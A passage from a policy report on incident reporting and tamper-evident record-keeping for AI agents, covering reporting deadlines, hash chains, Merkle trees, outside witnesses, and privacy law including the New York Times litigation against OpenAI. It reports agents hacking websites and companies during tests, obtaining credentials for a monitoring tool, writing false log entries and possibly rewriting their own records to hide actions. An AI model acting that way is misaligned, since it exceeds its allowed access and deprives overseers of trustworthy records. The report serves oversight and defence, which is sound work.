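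A shorter deadline would have made little difference to the public in this case, because OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July. It would also have helped little with Anthropic's April intrusions, which took at least 84 days to detect. If detection takes 84 days, a 15-day deadline allows 99 days between the event and the report, and a 72-hour deadline allows 87, which is only 12% less.

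Reporting deadlines are much more useful when a company already knows about an incident. Fischer and Presta describe two cases of late disclosure. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian government website with Medicare statistics, but waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

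OpenAI later apologised to Australia and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. That is a strong argument for the EU's approach of a quick, incomplete notice followed by a fuller report. Governments also need to give companies a secure address for sending both.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the think tank published in September 2026, uses the Hugging Face incident to argue for changes to the EU and state rules. GovAI recommends that lawmakers:

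1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to attribute an action to an agent
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry

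The second recommendation has the best evidence. The best documented incidents of 2026 happened during training and tests but still harmed outsiders, and whether the agent was a finished product makes little difference to a company it hacked.

Recommendations three to five address problems in the Hugging Face case. The outside investigators worked under OpenAI's terms, Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it, and OpenAI's rebuild wiped the old message board from the working server. A legal list of data to preserve would give staff a reason to check before they erased anything, though it would not prevent every such loss.

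The seventh recommendation is easy to overlook, but reports improve nothing if a regulator only files them away. GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to routinely share the lessons of an incident with one another. The first recommendation is the hardest to put into practice because near misses are numerous and difficult to define.

### Too many reports?

A proposal in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* compares the problem of defining an incident to the one a company faces when handling cyberattacks. The company will miss attacks if its definition is too narrow and overload its security team if it is too wide. If the definition is complicated, attackers can do more damage while staff work out whether it applies. The proposal would have developers notify the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident that threatens national security.

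Near misses could easily produce too many reports. If the developer with a million runs a day reported every case that remained after its review, it would send nearly 7,000 reports a year, more than half of them false alarms. That is roughly 70% of the number US regulators expect from the whole car industry. At the $500 assumed earlier for handling a false report, they would cost about $3.5 million. A developer with $500 million in revenue could afford that, since it is 0.7% of revenue, but officials would struggle to read all the reports.

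Governments could require an individual report within days for serious harm and serious losses of control, and a quarterly summary for near misses. The summary could give the number of runs, the number of near misses of each type and a few full examples. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an industry presentation at a NIST workshop, similarly distinguishes formal notifications to an authority from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. Near misses mostly belong in the second group, but one that suggests imminent danger, such as an agent almost gaining control of a power station, would need a formal notification.

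Under OpenAI's published framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, an example can merit publication even if it caused no harm, which is a much lower threshold than California's. But OpenAI cautions that the examples do not show how often such behaviour occurs, as THE Journal reports. The number of runs is essential because ten near misses would be alarming in a thousand runs but might show that the safeguards work in a billion.

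Reports can also leak dangerous information. An account of how an agent escaped may describe a weakness the company has not yet fixed, and a government database of such accounts would attract spies. This risk justifies controlling what a report contains and who can read it, but not withholding the report. The first notice needs only the time, the systems affected and a contact. The technical details can follow through a secure channel once the company has fixed the flaw.

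### Incidents that the rules overlook

The AI-specific reporting rules would probably not cover the furniture maker's wrong payment. The firm is not a frontier developer, and paying invoices is not a high-risk use under the AI Act. The federal guidance is voluntary and comes from the US government. The EU's general privacy law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches of personal data, but the wrong payment was not such a breach. If the same scaffolding fault made a thousand small firms pay fraudsters, each firm might treat its own payment as an isolated mistake.

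Legally requiring every small firm to report incidents would be excessive. A more practical approach would be to give small firms a short form that their software fills in from the activity record, and to require developers to look for patterns in the reports. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) also recommend infrastructure that reduces the burden of reporting, partly because they think New York's law gives some companies an incentive not to report.

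Matias and Zhang also object to defining the regulated models by the resources used to train them. A modest model with access to a bank account can do more damage than a powerful one that only answers questions. They would consider an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. These criteria would match the danger more closely, but a company can count its training operations more easily than it can measure autonomy, so regulators would need clear categories. Access to payments and the power to delete data would be sensible first categories.

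Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create a bigger gap. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto research in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. The developer of an open-weight model sees none of its activity records, so the developer may never learn of an incident. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting duties to extend along the whole supply chain. Cloud providers, tool providers and deployers could each report the part they can see. But someone who runs a harmful agent on a private computer will not report it, so the first report will have to come from a victim.

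Victims have the weakest position in the current rules. EU and state rules mainly require reports to authorities, who may not pass the information on. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* that even the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. This criticism is a little harsh, since the agencies list coordinating with affected parties before notifying the government, but both steps are voluntary. The law could require a company that discovers its agent in someone else's systems to tell the owner within a day and to give the times and accounts involved. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and each day without a warning made it more likely that their logs would expire.

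## How can records be protected from alteration?

Even an unexpired log can mislead people if someone has changed it. An attacker who broke into the furniture maker's server might delete the traces. The employee who wrote the scaffolding might edit the entry that shows the scaffolding was at fault. The operator, the company that runs the agent and keeps its log, might rewrite the whole log before a court asks for it. The agent might also overwrite the log, to hide something or by accident.

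The agent often has the easiest access to its own records. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* points out that operating systems restrict who can write to their logs and can allow entries to be added to a file but not changed. Most agents' logs lack that protection, and according to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), the agent itself writes the audit trail. Outside investigators found false entries in some of the transcripts from OpenAI's 2026 tests.

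### Write-once storage

The simplest protection is a write-once medium, such as paper or a recordable disc. In the 1980s Clifford Stoll, who was tracking a hacker, attached a printer to a networked computer to keep the log on paper. Schneier and Kelsey (1998) cite Stoll's printer in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* and explain that cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent one. Preventing deletion requires a write-once medium.

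Cloud companies now sell a software version of write-once storage that locks a file until a chosen date. The lock works only if the software has no flaws and no administrator can switch it off, so the furniture maker would be safer keeping its records in an account that its own staff do not administer. This storage also preserves mistakes, including personal data that the firm should never have recorded.

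### Hash chains

A hash function turns text of any length into a short number called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 32-byte digests. Changing one comma in the text produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to create two texts with the same digest.

In a hash chain, each entry's digest also depends on the digest before it:

*dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)*

Here *eᵢ* is the new entry and *H* is the hash function. A change to an old entry therefore changes every later digest.

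Suppose a toy function computes each new digest by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the new entry's number and keeping the last three digits. The furniture maker's log has three entries, one of which gives the code for the register lookup as 504, the standard web code for a time-out. The employee who wrote the scaffolding changes the code to 404, "not found", so that the model appears to have ignored a clear answer.

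| Entry | Number | Original digest | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice found | 212 | 212 | 212 |
| Register lookup | 504, changed to 404 | 988 | 888 |
| Payment | 8,460 | 376 | 676 |

The lookup's original digest is 988, the last three digits of 212 × 7 + 504 = 1,988. If the employee changes only the code, the stored digest no longer matches the entry. If the employee also corrects that digest to 888, the digest of the unchanged payment entry no longer matches. But the employee can recalculate the payment's digest too, which makes the altered log consistent. Only someone who had kept the original final digest, 376, could then detect the change.

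In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested what a chain can detect without such a copy. They edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 events. The chain revealed the changes at nine positions but not at the last entry, because no later digest depended on it. It also failed to reveal a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of a log and shows them to different people, because each version is consistent on its own.

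### Replacing the keys

An authentication code is like a digest, except that calculating it requires a secret key. An employee without the key could not have repaired the chain above. However, an attacker who takes over the server also gets the key, and could use it to forge the whole log. Schneier and Kelsey's method limits the damage by replacing the key after every entry:

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, *A₀*.
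2. The logging machine uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for the new entry and the chain before it.
3. It hashes the key to produce the next one, *Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)*.
4. It permanently erases the old key.

Suppose an attacker takes over the server after 500 entries. The server holds only the next key, and the attacker cannot reverse the hash function to recover the earlier ones. The attacker can delete old entries but cannot forge replacements. The trusted machine still has *A₀*, so it can recalculate every key, check every entry and detect the gap.

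An attacker who takes over the logging machine has working keys from then on and can write false entries with valid codes. Schneier and Kelsey accept that no security measure can protect those later entries. An operator who secretly kept a copy of the initial key, *A₀*, could forge the entire log, so the method is weaker against a dishonest operator than against an intruder.

The logging machine must also calculate each code before the attacker gains control. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) describe attacks that exploit the short delay in systems that queue events for later processing. Their system, Nitro, calculates the code immediately, inside the core of the operating system. Nitro also encrypts the codes it stores. One earlier system left them readable, so an attacker could delete the latest entries, put back an older code and leave a log that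 appeared complete.

### Merkle trees

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that proving one event belongs to a hash chain of 80 million events might require 800 megabytes of data. Their prototype, which uses a Merkle tree, needed 3 kilobytes.

To build a Merkle tree, the software hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the digests in pairs until only one, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the software supplies the neighbouring digest at each level. The person checking combines these with the entry's hash and sees whether the result matches the root.

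A log of 8 entries has three levels of pairs, so the proof takes 3 digests. A log of *n* entries takes about log₂ *n*. For 1,048,576 entries, that is 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the number of entries adds only 32 bytes to the proof.

The furniture maker could therefore show its insurer one payment and prove that it belongs to the log without revealing the other entries. Another short proof can show that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries, unchanged.

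Merkle trees already protect the certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* lets anyone with a signed receipt from a public certificate log demand proof that the log includes the certificate. If the log's operator cannot supply that proof, that is evidence that something is wrong.

These proofs are useful only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach warn that an operator who knows nobody will check an entry can change it undetected, so they call for frequent audits.

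### Outside witnesses

The furniture maker's server could email its latest digest to the firm's accountant every evening. The payments could not be read from the digest. If the firm rewrote Monday's log on Wednesday, the new version would not match the digest the accountant received on Monday. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, also acknowledges that only an outside copy can reveal that a privileged user has rebuilt the whole chain.

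The firm could still change Monday's entries until Monday evening. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate this unprotected period by multiplying the number of entries in a batch by the average time between them. With 100 entries per batch and one entry a second, it lasts 100 seconds. A dishonest operator could also delay sending a digest, so the witness should ask why when one does not arrive.

The witness could be a timestamping service, a public log or a public blockchain, though for a small furniture maker the accountant is probably enough. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that companies could record each other's digests, so that a rewritten log would conflict with several others. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, a blockchain's main advantage is that parties in a dispute need not have agreed in advance on whom to trust. If they already accept the same auditor, a timestamping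 service may be cheaper and simpler.

*NovaFabric* (2026) combines several of these methods by signing the record of a complete agent session, adding a trusted timestamp and entering the result in a Merkle log.

### Hardware attestation

A witness cannot tell whether the operator has replaced the recorder with a version that omits embarrassing entries. Hardware attestation lets an outsider check for this. A protected part of the processor hashes the recorder's code and signs the hash with a key that the operator cannot extract. The outsider then compares the hash with that of the published software.

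Bindschaedler and colleagues propose running the gateway that carries an agent's tool calls inside such hardware, but they have not built this. They note that a stolen attestation key or an unrecorded route around the gateway would defeat the design. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) also leaves attestation to future work. Its recorder, PunkGo, runs on people's own computers and keeps a Merkle log that resists tampering by agents. However, the computer's owner can stop the recorder and rebuild the log, which is a serious weakness if the owner is under investigation.

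The methods therefore suit different threats:

| Who might alter the record | Most useful protection | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker | Replacing keys, or copying entries to another machine at once | False entries after the break-in |
| Employee | A hash chain, with the latest digest held outside that person's control | Changes since the last digest |
| Operator | Outside witnesses, ideally with attestation | Leaving events out from the start |
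| Agent | A recorder on a machine the agent cannot control | Actions by a route that bypasses the recorder |

### What an intact log cannot prove

All these methods protect an entry after the recorder has written it, but they do not show that the entry was true or that the recorder included everything.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent whose scaffolding kept a hash chain over its own record. In 14 runs they made the scaffolding omit the model's reply, and in another 14 they made it add a sentence the model had never written. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

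Records can also be incomplete without intent to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. When the model sent several tool calls at once, the scaffolding rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. In one study, researchers made one careful alteration to each of 115 records and asked three AI models and a panel of people to spot the altered copies. The AI model with the fewest false alarms detected 49% of them, and the human panel detected 37%. Another AI model detected 85%, but it also judged 42% of the unaltered records to be altered.

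Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves more generally that a signature cannot reveal what a log omits. Suppose an agent sends two emails that a person approved and logs both. If it also sends a third, unapproved email and leaves it out, the log and its signatures are the same as if it had sent only two, so nobody can tell from the log alone whether the third email was sent.

### Comparing independent records

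The recorder should run where the agent cannot alter it, and investigators should compare its log with records that other parties wrote. Dai and colleagues tested this approach with a separate program that logged every message between the scaffolding and the model, every process the agent started and every file it changed. Anything missing from the agent's record was an omission, and any entry in that record with no match in the outside log was a fabrication or a rewrite.

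The researchers fixed their rules in advance and tested them on runs with a model from a different company. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand. Scaffolding legitimately adds some text, so a company would need to adapt the rules to its record format before relying on them.

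The outside log has to cover the agent's actions as well as its messages. In 14 runs, the researchers made the scaffolding change any failed software test to a pass before the model saw the result, so the message log contained the false result too. But the test program's exit code revealed the failure in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

An operator could rewrite the outside log too. To check for this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched. The furniture maker could ask its model developer for the same evidence, as long as the developer had not yet deleted its copies. The study covered only five coding agents and tasks of at most seven minutes, so longer office work might produce mismatches.

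NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a monitored gateway for agents' network traffic, which would be a natural place for an independent recorder. They also advise designing security on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, so the furniture maker's agent should have no password for the gateway or the log storage. This precaution is worth testing because OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool.

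The furniture maker could compare its records automatically every night, checking payments against the bank's list and register lookups against the accounting-software company's server log. The server log would probably show the time-out even if the scaffolding had recorded only an empty result. A monthly check would often be too late, because the software company deletes its log after seven days. Matching entries by a shared transaction number is safer than matching them by timestamp, since computers' clocks can differ.

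A mismatch between records does not always show what caused it. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which an agent's signed log contains three outgoing emails but the mail gateway recorded four. The agent might have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log might have dropped it, or a person might have used the same account. Giving the agent its own account would help to determine which happened. Zhao recommends that deployers name an independent recorder for every type of consequential action and routinely compare the records.

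Standards for protecting records from alteration are at an early stage, and the two proposals described here are individual drafts submitted to the IETF, not adopted standards. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user, the agent and the tool provider each keep records linked by shared identifiers. A separate service could store the records and add attestation or a public log where auditors need stronger evidence. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a log format with a hash chain and optional signatures.

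Dai and colleagues examined 16 current agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

### What does protection cost?

Hash chaining adds little delay for an agent. *AuditWeave* (2026) found that adding an event to a hash chain took 93 times as long as adding it to an unprotected list, but one processor core could still handle about 44,600 events a second. An agent usually waits far longer for its model to respond than it takes to log an event.

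| System | Speed | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder | About 48 microseconds per event, against 20 for a plain log | 512 bytes per event, against 272 |
| *AuditWeave* | About 22 microseconds per event | Not compared here |
| Zhang's PunkGo | Under 1.3 milliseconds per action; about 400 actions a second | 448-byte proof for a log of 10,000 entries |

The teams used different machines and counted different work, so these figures indicate scale but can't be used to rank the systems. Bindschaedler and colleagues relied mainly on simulated events, but they found a similar pattern in five real coding runs.

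If each of the developer's million daily runs produces 50 events, the average is 579 events a second, which one core could easily handle at *AuditWeave*'s speed. At 512 bytes each, the protected entries would take up about 26 gigabytes a day, or 0.5% of the 5 terabytes needed for the full records.

The price of a blockchain witness depends mainly on how often the company sends a digest and which chain it uses. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that 1,000 digests would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. One digest a minute would cost about $3.30 a day on the low-cost network and $9,900 a day on Ethereum.

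A full independent log takes more space. Dai and colleagues' outside log needed at least 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, and took up 2.78 times that space in the form they stored it. For the 1.8 terabytes of flagged runs that the developer preserves each year, such a log would add 2 to 5 terabytes, which is still affordable.

Tamper protection can slow a recorder so much that it loses entries. In stress tests of operating-system logs, Zhao and colleagues found that an earlier tamper-evident system lost between 31% and 98% of its entries, while the newer Nitro system lost at most about 2%. Agents produce far fewer events than an operating system, but a company should still test its recorder at the busiest time of the quarter.

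### Lawful deletion and lost keys

Deleting someone's data to comply with privacy law would break a hash chain, but a company can make the data unreadable instead. It encrypts the sensitive text and includes only its digest in the chain. To erase the text, it destroys the decryption key, and the chain still passes its check. *aiAuthZ* uses this method and adds an entry to the chain whenever it erases something.

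In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, destroying only an entry's key achieves nothing, because anyone with the key for the whole batch can calculate it again. The researchers also do not claim that destroying keys satisfies EU privacy law, since the remaining metadata might identify someone. Crosby and Wallach offer an alternative for old logs, in which the operator deletes entries under an agreed rule and proves that it deleted no others.

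A company could use a privacy request as a pretext to destroy evidence. A preservation trigger should therefore stop the encryption keys for the affected records from being destroyed until someone has reviewed the request. The log should also record who approved each erasure.

Losing a key by accident has the same effect as erasing the text on purpose. The digest would still prove that a record had existed, but investigators could not read the record. They also could not read it if the firm lost its only copy of the log, so the firm needs a copy on another machine. Backup keys reduce the risk of loss but give thieves more keys to steal. The furniture maker could split a backup key between its owner and its accountant, so that neither could use it alone. If a thief stole the key that signs new entries, the firm could no longer trust entries signed after the theft, but digests that the accountant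 already held would still reveal changes to earlier entries.

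## How can records be kept without needless intrusion on privacy?

Protecting a record from alteration also preserves any private information in it. An agent's record usually contains much more private information than a chat log, because the agent fetches material itself rather than relying only on what a user chooses to type.

Suppose the furniture maker's agent searches the mailbox for the word "invoice" and gets 40 emails. One is the bill it needs. The others might include an employee's invoice for physiotherapy, a customer's home address and an argument about a late payment. The scaffolding passes all 40 to the model, so they become part of the exact input, which investigators often need most. Unlike the office manager, the people who wrote the emails probably don't know that the firm uses an agent, and nobody asked their permission.

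Ezell and colleagues point out that an agent working through a browser can capture even more, because its log consists of snapshots of the browser. At one snapshot every five seconds, an eight-hour day produces 5,760 images, any of which might show a private message or a bank balance. The log may also contain passwords and access keys that the user gave the agent, which anyone who reads the log can use. Passwords and keys are the easiest items to leave out, because an investigator needs to know which account the agent used but almost never needs its password.

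### Workers in the record

An agent's records also contain information about the person working with it. They can show when an office manager started work, how quickly she approved each payment and how often she corrected the agent. Some of this is useful evidence. If she approved a payment two seconds after a four-page invoice appeared, she probably didn't read the invoice. But her employer could use the same times to rank her against colleagues or justify dismissing her.

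Consent is a poor safeguard at work, since an employee who depends on the job can't easily refuse. European courts look instead at whether the monitoring was justified. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an employee's messages to his brother and fiancée, sent from an account meant for communicating with customers. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of his right to privacy because the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether the employer had told him in advance how far the monitoring went, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

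A firm that deploys an agent could tell its staff what the record contains, bar managers from using it to measure staff performance, and replace names with codes that it reverses only for an investigation. If the firm has only one office manager, though, replacing that person's name with a code doesn't conceal who they are.

### Purpose, necessity and storage limits

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, such as a supplier's employee named in an email. A company must decide why it is collecting the data and may not later use it for an incompatible purpose. It may collect only what that purpose requires and keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires.

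The company also needs a legal basis for keeping incident records, most likely "legitimate interests". To rely on it, the company must have a genuine interest and need the data to serve that interest, and the interests of the people in the record must not outweigh the company's.

Necessity is the hardest part for the furniture maker to show. It needed the full input to find out why its agent paid a fraudster, and it could not have known beforehand which emails would matter. But if data could be kept just because it might be useful one day, the firm could keep anything forever. Keeping all records for a short time, and those linked to an actual event for longer, is easier to defend because the firm can give a reason for each period.

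Under the GDPR, a company may refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim, so the furniture maker could keep the forged invoice while it tries to recover its €8,460. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. The Act specifies little about what most of these logs must contain, so a firm may be able to satisfy both laws by keeping a sparse log for six months and the full text for a shorter time.

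The US has no general federal privacy law. California's privacy law covers employees as well as consumers and limits storage to what a company reasonably needs for the purposes it has disclosed, but it exempts most small firms.

### Keeping less but scanning more

Take the developer with a million runs a day again, and suppose it keeps flagged runs for a year. As before, its ordinary trigger catches 90% of serious runs with a 0.1% false alarm rate, and a more sensitive one catches 99% with a 2% rate. With the same 20-day average delay before people discover the missed incidents, the options compare like this:

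| Policy | Runs in storage at any time | Serious runs whose records are lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything for a year | 365 million | Almost none |
| 30-day window, ordinary trigger | 30.4 million | 2.2% |
| 7-day window, ordinary trigger | 7.4 million | 7.0% |
| 7-day window, sensitive trigger | 14.3 million | 0.7% |

With the ordinary trigger, nearly all the stored data is in the rolling buffer, so shortening the window protects privacy far more than making the trigger stricter. A short window with a sensitive trigger stores less than half as much data as a 30-day window with the ordinary trigger, and it loses fewer serious cases. However, the sensitive trigger puts many more harmless runs into long-term storage, and these comparisons use invented rates.

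The main objection to triggers is that software has to examine every run to detect the events that set them off. Under the GDPR, automated analysis counts as processing even if the software discards the data immediately afterward. In a 2020 case about state surveillance, the EU's Court of Justice treated automated analysis of all users' traffic and location data as a serious intrusion in itself. A company could avoid constant scanning by keeping everything and opening a file only after a complaint, but it would then hold a huge archive that could be stolen.

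Scanning is more intrusive when people read the results. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that reviewers at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent. The allegation is unproven, but it illustrates why false alarms matter for privacy. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the developer's reviewers would open 1,000 harmless runs a day.

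Scanning intrudes more on privacy when the software has to read more data. A rule that compares a payment's account number with an approved list reads only two fields, while a classifier that looks for suspicious reasoning reads the whole trace. A firm should therefore use the simple rule wherever it would catch the same incidents, and run it on the server that already handles the data. With those limits, event-triggered preservation is probably less intrusive than a complete archive.

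### The New York Times case

A court order can override a company's promise to delete data. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles, and other publishers later joined the litigation. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted". According to Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the order covered temporary chats and the outputs that paying customers received through OpenAI's API, which OpenAI previously kept for 30 days.

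The order applied whether or not a chat had anything to do with a newspaper, so it was in effect a preservation trigger with no threshold. OpenAI had told the court in January 2025 that it had no existing way to preserve only the conversations that referred to the publishers' content. The publishers argue in The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026) that this was false. Whoever is right, a company that can't pick out the relevant records may have to keep them all, which is a privacy argument for a searchable index.

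The duty to save new data lasted 136 days. *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended it as of 26 September but required OpenAI to keep what it had already saved. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK was excepted, and that OpenAI had to continue preserving outputs from certain agreed accounts. If someone in Ohio deleted a chat in June 2025, OpenAI might therefore still have had it that winter, but it was free to delete a similar chat from Berlin.

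The publishers also wanted to examine chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. They asked for 120 million but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025, OpenAI offered instead to search that sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

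According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026), Stein found three safeguards sufficient: a smaller number of chats, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that restricts how the parties use the chats. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary and deleted chats. The sample therefore excludes the deleted chats that the 2025 order had saved.

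Stein also reasoned that ChatGPT's users had voluntarily shared their conversations with OpenAI. That argument is weaker for agents, because their logs can include information from people who shared nothing with OpenAI, such as a physiotherapist whose invoice is in a furniture maker's mailbox.

OpenAI first produced the sample with 19 billion redactions, about 950 per chat. Wang called this "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work with fewer redactions (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). OpenAI supplied a new version a week later.

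*News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the publishers asked the court in July 2026 to sanction OpenAI, including by making it pay legal fees. The publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs despite the preservation order and had to replace about 5% of the sample as a result. They also allege that OpenAI already had 78 million chats with identifying details removed while it was telling the court that removing those details would be slow and costly.

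OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. It also accuses the publishers of seeking the conversations of users unconnected to the case. In early November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which could decide issues without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

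### What privacy measures cost an investigation

Redacting a record before storing it can destroy evidence. If the furniture maker's software blanked out every account number, investigators could not tell that the agent had paid an account other than the usual one. The software could instead replace each number with a code from a hash function that uses a secret key, so the same number always produces the same code. Investigators could then see that the account on the invoice matched the payment but not the register. If the function used no secret key, someone could recover an account number by hashing every possible number and comparing the codes. A computer that tries 100 million a second would get through all 10 billion ten-digit numbers in 100 seconds.

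Automatic redaction misses some personal details. If it catches 99% of them and a record contains 200, the chance that it catches them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Ezell and colleagues propose putting redacted logs in incident reports while keeping complete ones for investigators who need them. This preserves the evidence but leaves the private data in storage.

A firm can reduce that risk by storing content separately from metadata and deleting it sooner. It might delete screenshots after a week, text after a month, and metadata such as times, tool names and sizes after a year. For the wrong payment, the metadata would show a register lookup that returned nothing and a payment a few seconds later. That would be enough to raise suspicion, but not to reveal the rule about the register or the model's reasoning. Metadata can be sensitive too, since regular payments to a clinic may reveal that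 someone is ill.

Encryption can keep the full content while preventing any one person from reading it. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is a number, and each holder receives a point on a line that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Suppose the key is 42 and the line is

*y = 42 + 17x*

The furniture maker's owner receives the point (1, 59), its accountant (2, 76) and its lawyer (3, 93). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key. Someone with only one point can't work out the key, because a line can be drawn from that point to any possible key. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like a clock.

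Splitting the key can delay or block an investigation. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of being unavailable, a key that needs both of two holders can't be used about 10% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a key that needs any two of three. Triggers that depend on the text have to check it before the software encrypts it. A split key protects well against thieves and curious employees, but a court can order the holders to combine their shares.

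Analysts can use aggregate analysis to find patterns without seeing individual conversations. Anthropic introduced one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation, the software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group in general terms. The system then removes groups that are too small and descriptions that still contain private details. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken Anthropic's rules.

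A similar system for agents might reveal that hundreds of firms' agents were paying unlisted accounts after failed lookups. It would miss a fault at one firm, because it would leave out small groups, which are the most likely to identify someone. It also couldn't show why an agent made a particular payment, so investigators would still need the original record. Aggregate analysis is therefore most useful as a trigger for saving those records before they expire.

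### Zero data retention

A hospital or a law firm has good reasons to want a zero-data-retention contract. Thieves can't steal text that the developer never stored, and OpenAI said in 2025 that the preservation order did not affect API customers with such contracts. But if the hospital's agent harms a patient, the developer can't examine the run or compare it with similar failures elsewhere.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that restrictive criteria for who qualifies could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. This makes sense for misuse, because a fraudster wants to leave no record and a developer can check who its customers are. The criteria do much less to prevent accidents, because a reputable hospital's agent can misread an empty result as easily as the furniture maker's did. They could also exclude a small clinic whose patients need as much privacy as a large hospital's.

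For agents, a better criterion would be whether the customer keeps adequate records. Chan and colleagues note that deployers can in principle see an agent's inputs but may choose not to store them, out of respect for users' privacy. A hospital could store the inputs and tool results on its own server, with a split key and preservation triggers for high-stakes actions, so that the data stays with an organisation that already has it. Developers could require this only for agents that can make payments, delete data or contact people, and have an auditor check that the records exist.

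The reasoning trace is harder to keep this way, because developers often don't show customers the full text. OpenAI's API can return an encrypted copy of the trace to customers with zero data retention, so that an agent can continue its work without OpenAI storing anything. If the customer saved that copy and the developer kept the key, neither could read the trace alone, and an investigator would need both to cooperate. The developer would have to keep its old keys for as long as customers might need the records.

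## Who may see the records, and on what terms?

A company that holds part of an agent's record may prefer not to share it. Even if the record is complete and unaltered, no one else can use it unless a contract, a law or a court obliges the company to produce it.

Nine groups could have a reason to ask for the record of an agent's failure:

| Who | What they need | Risk of giving it | What the law grants |
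|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The developer's part of the record, such as the reasoning trace | Rivals could train their own models on the traces | Mostly what the contract says |
| Developer | The deployer's inputs, tool results and scaffolding logs | Exposes the deployer's staff and customers | Mostly what the contract says |
| User | Proof of their own instructions and approvals | The same run contains other people's data | In the EU, a copy of the personal data about them |
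| Injured third party | Evidence of the cause and of who is responsible | Reveals more than the claim requires | Usually nothing without a lawsuit |
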